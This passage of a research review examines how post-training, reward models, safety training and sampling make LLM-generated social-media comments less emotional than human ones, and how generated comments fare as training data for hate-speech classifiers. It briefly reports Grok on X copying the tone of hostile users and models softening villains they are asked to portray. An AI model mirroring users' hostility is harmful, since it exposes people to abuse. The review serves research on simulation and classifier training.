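Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue the same short stories: the base model and one version from after each stage. A classifier labelled the emotion of every sentence. These are the shares for stories from *The New Yorker*:

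| Emotion | Base model | Human authors | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

The base model wrote more dramatically than the human authors, and the final model wrote more flatly than they did. The final model is closer to the human authors than the base model was on conflict and surprise, and equally far from them on neutral sentences. These shares don't support Li and colleagues' description of the final model as further from the human authors, although its style did move further from theirs. Sadness and warmth changed little after supervised fine-tuning, so the training didn't flatten every emotion.

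The prompt could explain part of the change in the first step of this comparison, because the base model received only the story, while the tuned versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue it. The tuned versions all had the same prompt, though, and variation in style between stories still fell from 84% of the human level after supervised fine-tuning to 49% after preference training. This is good causal evidence that preference training reduces variety, although it comes from fiction rather than comments.

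Other studies differ on which training stage reduces variety most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how many next tokens a model effectively chooses between. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) links such differences to the training data. Variety fell most in supervised fine-tuning when the example answers came from only two other models, and most in preference training when they came from a wider range of sources.

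Tuning can also add emotion. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) finds that tuning made Google's Gemma more prone to express distress, and that further preference training cut the share of highly frustrated answers from 35% to 0.3%. These answers are in the model's own voice, not an imitated person's, but the results show that whether training adds or removes emotion depends on which answers it rewards.

### Why summaries turn neutral

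Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, choosing texts with clear positive or negative sentiment. The training maximises the average value of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)].

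Here *R* is the score that a reward model trained on human preferences gives summary *y* of text *x*. π is the probability of that summary under the model being trained, and π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under the supervised model that training started from. The second term, called the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

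The researchers measured how much sentiment scores varied across summaries. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse summaries without a separate reward model. The last column gives the change from the supervised model.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
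| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| RLHF | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| RLHF | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

Variance fell in all six cases. The paper's headline figure for RLHF is 30–40%, but the size of the drop depends on β more than that range suggests. Low variance doesn't prove neutrality, since equally cheerful summaries would have no variance either. But three people who rated 50 pairs of summaries agreed that the RLHF ones were more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the supervised ones. This is causal evidence that preference training can flatten sentiment, at least in summaries.

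The paper's explanation is less convincing. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because a larger β went with lower variance. In theory, the penalty should have the opposite effect. The policy that maximises the objective is

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β),

so as β grows, the model should return to its starting point. Suppose the supervised model writes "deeply concerning" 30% of the time and a flat alternative 70% of the time, and the reward model scores the flat version 0.1 higher. After training, the emotional version's share would be 5% with β at 0.05, 14% at 0.1 and 21% at 0.2. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve more of the emotion.

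In the experiments, the summaries moved furthest from the supervised model when the penalty for moving away was strongest. The same pattern appeared with DPO, where β also controls the strength of the penalty, and in a measure of overlap with reference summaries. Incomplete training or an error in the set-up could be the cause. Until someone explains the pattern, it is safer to attribute the reduced variance to preference training than to the penalty.

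To trace the cause more directly, the researchers developed a method called policy attribution. They split the training objective into the reward, the KL penalty and clipping, which limits the size of each update. For each emotional word, they added up gradients over 50 small steps to estimate whether each part had made the word more or less likely.

| Part of the objective | Share of its effect that favoured emotional words | Share that suppressed them |
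|---|---|---|
| Reward | 42% | 58% |
| KL penalty | 18% | 82% |
| Clipping | 25% | 75% |

The KL penalty's real share of the suppression is unknown, because the table doesn't give the total size of each part's effect. The paper reports a share of about 82%, but each row of the table adds up to 100%, so 82% is the suppressing share of the penalty's own effect. If the three parts had effects of equal total size, the penalty would account for 0.82 / (0.58 + 0.82 + 0.75), or 38%, of all suppression. If its total effect were a tenth as large as each of the others', it would account for about 6%.

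The paper also concludes that Finnish and Hungarian summaries lost more sentiment than English ones. Yet English had the lowest variance after RLHF, at 0.121, compared with 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian. We can't tell from these figures which language lost the most without knowing each language's variance before RLHF.

### A taste for the typical

The reward used in training may also make comments more neutral. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research by Zhang and colleagues, which found that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this preference, which is called typicality bias.

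The formula for the best policy shows what such a bias would do. Suppose annotators' ratings include a bonus of α × log π<sub>ref</sub> for familiar answers. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

π<sub>ref</sub><sup>1 + α/β</sup>.

A post might have three possible replies: a neutral one with a probability of 50%, a cheerful one with 30% and an angry one with 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%, so the most likely reply becomes more likely and the other two less likely. If the cheerful reply had started at 50%, its probability would have risen instead, so the same bias could make text more neutral in one setting and more positive in another. No experiment on comments has tested this explanation.

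Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked directly for a preference for positive words and found mixed results. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. The pattern reversed with a negative question, so it probably reflects which words suit the question. The models also overvalued common tokens, which fits typicality bias better than it fits a general preference for positive words.

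### Safety training and refusals

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and refusals can skew a collection of comments even if the remaining comments are perfect imitations. Suppose 20 of 100 people would write something hostile, and a model refuses to imitate 16 of them. If a researcher discards the refusals, only 4 of the remaining 84 comments are hostile, so the hostile share falls from 20% to about 5%.

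Models may also soften a character without refusing to play it. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of leading models play 800 fictional characters, and used language models to score how faithfully they did so. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was from flawed but good characters to egoists. Models would rarely refuse to portray selfishness, so refusals probably aren't the main problem.

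Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training and report that models with more safety training did especially badly. But those models also differ from the others in their data, size and other training. The villains might also be harder to play, and the study has no human actors for comparison. A causal test would have the same model play the same characters before and after safety training.

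The conversation can override any politeness a model learns in training. *@GrokSet* finds few toxic replies by Grok on X, but many of these copy the tone of a hostile user. A model that shows no hostility in a calm thread may therefore become hostile in an angry one.

### The text a model reads first

There is causal evidence that the mix of text in pretraining affects toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small OLMo model on the same amount of clean web text and different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained each version twice. The more 4chan text a base model was trained on, the more toxic its output was.

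Steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text, changed the ranking. With steering, models pretrained on a moderate share of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models pretrained on none, apparently because they had learned to distinguish toxic from harmless text more clearly. The forum text in a model's pretraining therefore doesn't determine how hostile its comments will be after later training.

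The evidence that training data causes skews in stance is only correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the positions in training data with those that models express on eight policy issues, and finds a correlation of 0.88. If each issue counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining datasets also contained similar positions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model trained on different text would express different ones.

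### Prompts and random draws

Experiments that change only the prompt give clear evidence of what causes a skew. Removing one guideline from Grok's instructions made its explanations of abortion posts more balanced, and deleting lists of loves and hates from personas made their ratings of political parties less extreme. Each result applies only to the model and prompt tested, but researchers can easily repeat the experiment on others.

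Skews also depend on how the software draws each token at random. It usually divides each token's raw score by a number called the temperature, then converts the scores to probabilities with the same formula that classifiers use. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. But raising the temperature can still leave a large skew in place. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asks models to choose evenly between options, and they give the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favourite's raw score is over 14 higher than the alternative's. A gap of 14 makes the favourite about 1.2 million times as likely at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2.

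Temperature is also unlikely to explain why imitated posts are more positive, because in the 2024 study of GPT-3.5-turbo, the positive share rose on every platform at all three temperature settings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that models can also produce text that varies more than the human text, depending on the model and dataset.

### The computational Turing test

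Pagan and colleagues compared models and remedies on the same task, replying to a post as a particular social-media user would. They used a version of the Turing test in which a classifier, instead of a person, tries to tell machine text from human text. The lower the classifier's accuracy, the more alike the two kinds of text are.

Four of the nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B. The other five were tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 8B. Each model wrote one-sentence replies to 20 posts per user, or 5,000 replies on X, 9,840 on Reddit and 1,180 on Bluesky.

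For each model and platform, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to tell human replies from generated ones, using equal numbers of each. They then tested it on new replies, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a persona in the prompt, accuracy was always at least 85%. By the earlier guessing-game formula, the total variation distance between human and generated replies was therefore at least 0.70. A classifier using only the sentiment label could have reached at most 62% accuracy on GPT-4o's election tweets, so much of the difference probably lies outside sentiment.

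The human replies came from different conversations than the generated ones, so the classifier could have used differences in topic to tell them apart. Training it to separate two sets of human replies from different conversations would show how much topic helps. This affects the classifier's absolute accuracy more than the comparison between models, because all the models answered the same posts.

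Base models came closer to human text than tuned ones on all three platforms. The best evidence is the pair of Llama 3.1 8B models, which differ mainly in tuning. The other comparisons are weaker because the two Mistral models are from different releases and the rest come from different developers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also finds that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall across several genres.

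Using a larger model didn't help, but this conclusion depends on a single comparison. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version, and sometimes did worse, but the study included no other large model. Bian and colleagues found that two reasoning models wrote less positively than six others in simulated chats, but the two groups differed in much more than their ability to reason.

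To find out what distinguished generated replies from human ones, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on interpretable features such as length, emojis, VADER sentiment and toxicity. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. The replies also differed in Empath's word categories for positive emotion, affection and optimism on more than one platform, and in those for aggression and power on Reddit.

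A model's comments can be hard to tell from people's and still differ from them in emotion. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for BERT to distinguish from people, but they were also among those that differed from people in the most Empath categories. Detection accuracy therefore can't replace separate measurements of sentiment and toxicity.

### What brought the replies closer

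The researchers then added information to the prompt one step at a time, and finally fine-tuned the models.

| Step | Effect on BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Persona written from the user's past replies | Almost none, sometimes slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's past replies | About 2–6 points lower |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | A further 2–10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning on the training replies | Mixed, and higher for some base models |

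The best combination for each model usually lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and base models ended up between 75% and 85%. Tuned models improved more, especially from fine-tuning, perhaps because they had more of an assistant's style to remove. Each step was added to the previous ones, so the results don't show how much the retrieved posts would help without the examples.

The remaining differences were largely emotional. On X, the number of Empath categories that often differed fell from roughly 15–20 to seven, and only three models still contributed to them. Replies still differed in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit. Toxicity became relatively more important for telling the replies apart on X and Reddit, but the gap in toxicity didn't necessarily grow, since a feature's relative importance also rises when other differences shrink.

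Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, also found that examples worked better than descriptions. They had the tuned Llama 3.1 8B predict replies by 650 English-speaking users of X, before and after further fine-tuning on replies by 3,800 other users. In the table, the length ratio is the generated length divided by the human length. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings, so lower is better.

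| Information about the user | Length ratio, before | Distance, before | Length ratio, after | Distance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 0.615 | 1.00 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.513 | 0.94 | 0.407 |
| Up to 29 past replies | 1.12 | 0.428 | 1.09 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.420 | 0.96 | 0.397 |

Giving the model only a biography made the content more like the real reply, but the text was almost five times too long. Giving it past replies fixed the length and improved the content more than the biography did. Once the model had them, the biography added almost nothing.

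Fine-tuning helped most when the model had no information about the user. Its distance fell from 0.615 to 0.418, slightly lower than that of an untuned model given both a biography and past replies. Much of the benefit therefore comes from learning what replies on X look like in general, and only a little from learning about the individual.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each generated reply was to what the user actually wrote. The prompts and tuning that made replies sound more human lowered the median cosine similarity from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

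Part of this trade-off may come from how similarity is measured. Suppose someone answers news of a bike-lane vote with "lol finally". A model that writes "about time" has captured both the tone and the stance, but the two replies share no words and have little content for an embedding to compare. A long, formal reply about bike lanes might score higher. Stance labels for the same replies would show whether the models had changed what people were saying.

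Another test of the trade-off gave different results. The researchers had each model write 20 replies to every post, then chose either the one most similar to the real reply or the one a classifier rated most like human writing. Choosing by similarity raised the median similarity to 0.51 on Bluesky, 0.36 on Reddit and 0.32 on X. Choosing by human style lowered BERT's accuracy by about 5 to 10 points and left similarity at 0.32, 0.19 and 0.17.

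Among a model's own candidate replies, sounding human and getting the meaning right look almost unrelated. The method that selects for one and the method that selects for the other chose the same reply 5–10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. The researchers conclude that the two goals compete, but if human-sounding replies were usually worse in meaning, the overlap should have been below chance. A method that considered both might find a reply that is reasonably good at each.

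Both methods require 20 times as many replies. Choosing by similarity also requires the real reply, so it can show what a model is capable of but can't help a simulation predict what someone would say next.

Schwager and colleagues found no such trade-off in English, where fine-tuning Llama brought its replies closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German, the wording improved but the meaning hardly changed. In Luxembourgish, where the model was weakest, fine-tuning corrected the length of the replies but moved their meaning further from that of the real ones, raising the distance from 0.579 to 0.605. Small models may learn the form of comments in a language more easily than what people use them to say.

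### Why the fine-tuning results differ

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* reports a clearer benefit from fine-tuning than the computational Turing test does. After training on 5,000 examples, Qwen3 8B wrote replies closer to human ones on every group of features, in English and German. A classifier separating human, prompted and fine-tuned replies reached an F1 of 0.80 for the prompted English replies but only 0.64 for the fine-tuned ones.

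The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement about fine-tuning. Qwen3 and all the models that Schwager and colleagues tested were already tuned as assistants, and such models also gained most from fine-tuning in Pagan and colleagues' study. The poor results came mainly from base models, which had less assistant style to remove. Pagan and colleagues also added fine-tuning after examples and retrieved posts had already closed part of the gap.

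Fine-tuning a small model takes little computing time. Each Qwen3 model took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. Getting the data is harder, because developers need thousands of real replies. Both research groups acknowledge that the users whose posts they trained on hadn't explicitly agreed to have their writing imitated.

### Aiming for a target sentiment

Some newer remedies correct sentiment directly. Krasitskii and colleagues reduced the KL penalty for emotional words by 30% in one version and 50% in another. Sentiment variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158 and 0.167 respectively, recovering 42% and 52% of the variance that RLHF had removed. The paper gives smaller figures of 18% and 22%, apparently from a different calculation. Overlap with reference summaries fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points on a score of about 37. The method requires retraining the model and a reliable way to identify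 emotional words.

Another approach is to specify the sentiment of each sentence. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) uses special tokens to represent sentiment values between −1 and +1, and fills a gap in a text with a sentence intended to match the chosen value. This gives researchers fine control, but someone has to choose the values, and the model can match them by changing what the sentence says. Stance requires separate remedies, such as the longer reasoning and impartial review that helped GPT-5.4 preserve mild opinions.

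Verbalized sampling needs no training. The researcher asks the model for several replies with a probability for each, then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it to get around typicality bias. It works only as well as the model's description of how people reply, and the model has to write extra text for every comment. It also suits generating comments in a batch better than simulating users who each answer in a separate call. Using several models can also add variety, especially in training data for classifiers.

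Resampling changes which comments are kept after the model has written them. Only 23.3% of GPT-4o's election tweets were negative, compared with 38.3% of the real ones. To get 1,000 tweets with the real shares of all three labels, a researcher would generate about 1,644, keep all 383 negative ones, and randomly discard about two-thirds of the positive ones and a fifth of the neutral ones. The researcher has to generate far more when the model rarely writes a certain kind of comment. If 5% of human comments are hostile but only 0.1% of a model's are, the researcher needs 50 times as many comments as they will keep.

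Even when the overall shares match, individual comments can have the wrong sentiment, such as an angry reply from an imitated user who would have been pleased. Resampling can also create a skew if the classifier makes different errors on the two collections. In the earlier example, both collections were 40% negative, but the classifier reported 34% for the human comments and 42% for the generated ones. Resampling the generated comments until the classifier reported 34% would reduce their true negative share to about 34%, creating a real gap of about 6 points between the collections.

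## What happens when generated comments train hate-speech and other content classifiers?

Classifiers trained only on generated comments usually do worse on human comments than classifiers trained on human ones. The gap is small for some tasks and very large for others, such as recognising sarcasm. Adding generated comments to human training data often helps a little, mainly with classes that have few human examples. For hate speech, the best small detectors trained entirely on generated text now perform nearly as well as those trained on human posts. Testing them on generated text, however, overstates their performance.

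### What a classifier learns from generated abuse

During training, a classifier picks up whatever separates the classes in its examples, whether or not that has anything to do with abuse. A very simple classifier might add up a weight for each word *w* in a comment:

weight(*w*) = log [P(*w* | abusive) / P(*w* | harmless)].

Suppose a language model has written all the abusive examples about a bike lane, and "pathetic" occurs in 20% of them but only 1% of the harmless comments. The classifier gives the word a weight of log 20, or 3.0, and so treats it as strong evidence of abuse. If "clowns" occurs in 1% of both, its weight is zero, and the classifier misses a real comment calling the council clowns. Classifiers built on pretrained models such as BERT generalise better because their pretraining already links the two insults. But they can also learn subtler patterns in the writing of the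 model that produced the examples.

A classifier makes different errors depending on whether its generated training examples are too mild or too unlike real abuse. On a hypothetical hostility scale from 0 to 10, harmless training comments score 1, and the classifier puts its cut-off halfway between the classes. If the generated abuse is mild and scores 3, the cut-off is 2, and the classifier flags blunt but legitimate complaints. If the generated abuse is severe and scores 9, the cut-off is 5, and the classifier misses real abuse that scores 4. Mild examples alone therefore cause false alarms, but the classifier is also likely to miss real abuse that looks different from them, for example because it relies on slang or sarcasm that the model never wrote.

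Classifiers trained on generated text pick up its peculiarities. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers for film reviews, news topics and spam. Those trained partly or wholly on generated text were more confident about generated text than those trained only on human text. With 200 queries, the researchers could tell the two kinds apart about 87% of the time.

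Testing a classifier on generated comments can greatly overstate its accuracy on human ones. In *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), cyberbullying classifiers trained on generated data were more than 90% accurate on generated messages but less than 83% accurate on human ones.

### Wrong labels

The easiest way to label a generated comment is by its prompt, counting it as bullying if the developer asked for bullying. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, tested how often models produce what the prompt requests. They compared chats by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok-2 with ten WhatsApp conversations in which teenagers played bullies, victims and supporters. Three experts judged excerpts of 20 messages without knowing who or what had written them. By majority vote, every human, Llama and Grok excerpt contained bullying,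 but only 16 of GPT-4o's 24 excerpts (66.7%) did. With so few excerpts, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

The damage depends on what the mislabelled comments look like. Suppose half the training data is labelled "abusive", and a third of that half is ordinary harmless comments. A well-fitted classifier would then score ordinary comments at 0.25 instead of nearly zero, still below the usual cut-off of 0.5. But if the mislabelled comments are all polite complaints, and the harmless half contains few of those, the classifier learns to label polite complaints as abuse. The second case is more likely when a model softens the abuse it writes.

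Labelling each generated text separately avoids assuming that it matches its prompt. For *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote 791,283 usable texts about 34 identity groups. Half of the requests were for negative views, but only 13.9% of the texts were labelled hateful, meaning that at least four of six automatic judges agreed on that label.

People then checked 400 of these labels. The majority of three annotators agreed with the judges on 87% of the texts. When all three annotators agreed, the judges matched them on 276 of 281 texts. On the 119 texts where the annotators disagreed, the judges matched the majority on about 72, or 61%, which is not much better than a coin toss.

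Using several models to label text helps less if they all make the same mistake. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes older models that consistently labelled too little text abusive and models trained on human preferences that labelled too much. A panel drawn entirely from one of these groups would share that group's bias.

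### Missing kinds of abuse

Correct labels don't help a classifier learn kinds of abuse that are missing from its training data. In the teenagers' chats, general insults made up 42% of the labels for harmful messages, curses and exclusion 20%, and defamation 11%. Llama wrote much less defamation and body shaming than the teenagers did, and seldom had characters encourage others to join in the abuse. GPT-4o also wrote too little body shaming and encouragement, while Grok-2 wrote too many sexist insults and attacks on relatives.

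Part of this difference may come from the labelling, since experts labelled the human chats and GPT-4o labelled the generated ones. The human chats were also few and staged.

The generated chats also simplified the victims' friends. In the human chats, these friends often retaliated, and 20% of their messages were commands or accusations, compared with 9% of the bullies' messages. Apologies or defences made up 25% of the friends' messages in the human chats, but 71% in those generated by GPT-4o, 81% in Llama's and 99% in Grok-2's. A classifier trained on the generated chats would have few examples of friends who retaliate, and it could easily mistake a real one for a bully.

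Suppose a classifier trained on generated comments catches 90% of abuse of the kinds in its training data but only 30% of other abuse. If the other kinds make up 30% of the abuse on a platform, the classifier catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72%, of the total. It would still score 90% on a test made of comments from the same generator. Training it on ten times as many generated comments wouldn't raise the 72% if they left out the same kinds of abuse.

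### A small stock of insults

A model can generate every kind of abuse yet repeat the same few words for each. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, studied this problem in detoxification, the task of rewriting abusive comments politely while keeping their meaning. Training requires pairs of abusive and polite sentences. They had several language models write the abusive half, trained BART, a smaller model, on each set of pairs, and tested it on abusive text written by people.

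The other half of the pairs came from ParaDetox, a human-made collection of such pairs that also supplied the test, and from a set of negative film reviews. The combined score in the table covers politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. The ranges cover five generators.

| Training pairs | Different insults in training | Combined score | Different insults left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
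| Human | 390 | 0.481 | 34 |
| Generated from ParaDetox | 293–367 | 0.428–0.459 | 36–45 |
| Generated from film reviews | 326–386 | 0.322–0.362 | 40–49 |

Pletenev and colleagues report a drop of up to 30% and attribute it to a narrow vocabulary. The generated abuse was repetitive. One model, Qwen3 32B, used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

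A narrow range of insults can't explain the largest drop, which occurred with the film reviews, because for every generator the pairs made from film reviews contained more different insults than those made from ParaDetox. Their scores fell mainly because the rewrites strayed from the original meaning. When the source sentences resembled the test, the loss was only 5–11%. A narrow vocabulary may account for some of that loss, but the mismatch between film reviews and social-media comments better explains the further loss with film reviews.

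### Proportions unlike the platform's

Training sets often contain equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments, while abuse is rare on most platforms. Balance helps a classifier learn a rare class, but it also makes the scores too high. If ρ is the share of abuse in training and π is its share on the platform, the correction is

odds on the platform = odds in training × [π / (1 − π)] / [ρ / (1 − ρ)].

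A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With ρ at 50% and π at 1%, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. A moderator who removed every comment with a raw score above 0.9 could delete many harmless ones.

This is the easiest of the four faults to fix, because the developer needs only a good estimate of how common abuse is on the platform. But the formula assumes that abusive and harmless comments each look the same in training as on the platform. It can't add a missing kind of abuse or correct a wrong label.

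### When generated comments replace human ones

The results of training experiments depend mainly on how subjective the task is, whether generated comments replace or supplement human ones, and where the test comments come from. An early study by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, shows the effect of subjectivity most clearly. They used GPT-3.5 to write training data for ten tasks, then trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of human and generated text and compared them on human text.

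Classifiers trained on human data scored an average of 16.9 points higher in macro-F1 than those trained on text that GPT-3.5 wrote without examples. When GPT-3.5 saw some human examples first, the reported gap shrank to 6.7 points. That gap should be about 7.2 points, because the published table lists the drop for film reviews as 1.6 points, but the score fell by 6.6, from 89.0 to 82.4.

Li and colleagues also had 54 crowd workers compare how objective the tasks were. The table shows RoBERTa's macro-F1 on some of these tasks, ordered from most objective to most subjective.

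| Task | Human data | Generated without examples | Generated from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Spam | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
| Emotions in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 |

The classifiers also did better on individual texts whose labels people agreed on. Subjectivity is not the only possible cause, because recognising sarcastic headlines also takes political knowledge, and the generated text lagged further behind the human text in variety on the more subjective tasks. Tweet irony was an exception, where the classifier trained on text generated from examples beat the one trained on human tweets by 9.3 points. The researchers suggest this is because the model was good at writing irony, but they didn't test that explanation.

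GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these gaps don't predict what a current model would achieve. But other early comparisons point the same way. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, which covers ten social-science tasks and data from GPT-4 and Llama 2, classifiers trained on human-labelled data consistently did as well or better.

*Synthetic vs. Gold* found a smaller gap in its cyberbullying experiments, which help show where the gap comes from. A classifier trained on human messages with human labels was 81.5% accurate. Accuracy was 79.1% with human messages labelled by a language model, and 75.8% with generated messages. Machine labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points, and replacing the human messages with generated ones lowered it by another 3.3. This split is approximate because a model may make different labelling errors on generated messages than on human ones.

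Training a classifier on generated text is sometimes unnecessary because a language model can do the labelling itself. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, tested four tasks in eight languages. For three of the tasks, a classifier trained on generated data did at least as well as having a small open model label the text directly. The exception was tweet sentiment, where GPT-4 labelled the tweets better than a simple classifier trained on all the human-labelled data.

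### When generated comments supplement human ones

A developer who has some human comments can add generated ones to them. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, simulated this by removing half of the training data in four hate-speech datasets and replacing it in different ways. The table gives the average macro-F1 on held-out human text from the same datasets.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
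|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Half, plus text by GPT-4.1 nano | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Half, plus text by GPT-4o | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| Half, plus text by Mistral 7B, written from examples | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Half, plus comments translated into German and back | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Half, plus text by ToxiGAN | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| All the human data | 54.8 | 57.6 |

Removing half of the human data lowered performance by only 1.6 points for BERT and 2.4 for RoBERTa, so the potential gain from generated data was small. ToxiGAN recovered slightly more than the full loss with BERT and nearly all of it with RoBERTa. It uses a large language model only for neutral text, while a much smaller generator, trained on the real abuse, writes the abusive examples. The result therefore isn't evidence that large language models write good training data.

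GPT-4o's text improved classification on some datasets and worsened it on others. With BERT, it raised the score on racist and sexist tweets from 74.8 to 77.6, higher than the score with the full human data. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, it lowered the score from 41.6 to 38.4. Li, Fillies and Paschke suspect that safety training made the generated text less abusive, which would fit the loss of hostility in paraphrases. However, they did not measure the toxicity of GPT-4o's text, only that of text from ToxiGAN and an older generator.

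Polite models may be better at writing subtle abuse than crude abuse. *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* (Kruschwitz and Schmidhuber, 2024) reports that generated data had mixed results for toxicity detection but improved the detection of patronising and condescending language. The survey by Kath and colleagues describes ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 statements about demographic groups that GPT-3 generated in 2022. Training on ToxiGen improved classifiers most on implicit abuse, which contains no obvious insults. This evidence is only suggestive, because no study here compares subtle and crude abuse from the same model as training data.

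### Mixing models and topics of discussion

If one model leaves gaps in a dataset, others may fill some of them. Tripto and colleagues tested this on comments about nearly 7,500 YouTube videos from 46 news, pop-culture and technology channels. They used 35 models from nine providers, with up to about 15 per video.

In some tests, the researchers gave the models summaries that each described one "aspect" of the human discussion, such as technical comparisons of a phone or short jokes that regular viewers understand. They found eight or nine aspects per video by grouping similar comments.

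Aspects broadened the comments' subjects and wording, while mixing models broadened their tone. Most of the benefit of mixing came from the first few models, and models from different providers added more variety than models from the same provider. Changing a single model's sampling settings made almost no difference. Human comments were still the most varied.

To find out whether the generated comments were useful training data, Tripto and colleagues trained BERT to recognise six emotions and neutral text. They tested every version on the same human-written comments. The table shows each version's macro-F1 and its F1 scores for four of the emotions.

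| Training data | Macro-F1 | Fear | Anger | Disgust | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| One model | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Several models | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| One model, with aspects | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Several models, with aspects | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Human and generated comments | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

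Generated comments were almost as useful as human ones here, and combining them was slightly better than using either alone. Essentially all of that improvement came from the fear class, whose score rose by 0.15. Macro-F1 averages over seven classes, so this raised it by 0.15 / 7, or about 0.02. The scores for anger and disgust didn't change, and the score for surprise fell slightly. The generated comments apparently helped by supplying more examples of a class the human data covered poorly.

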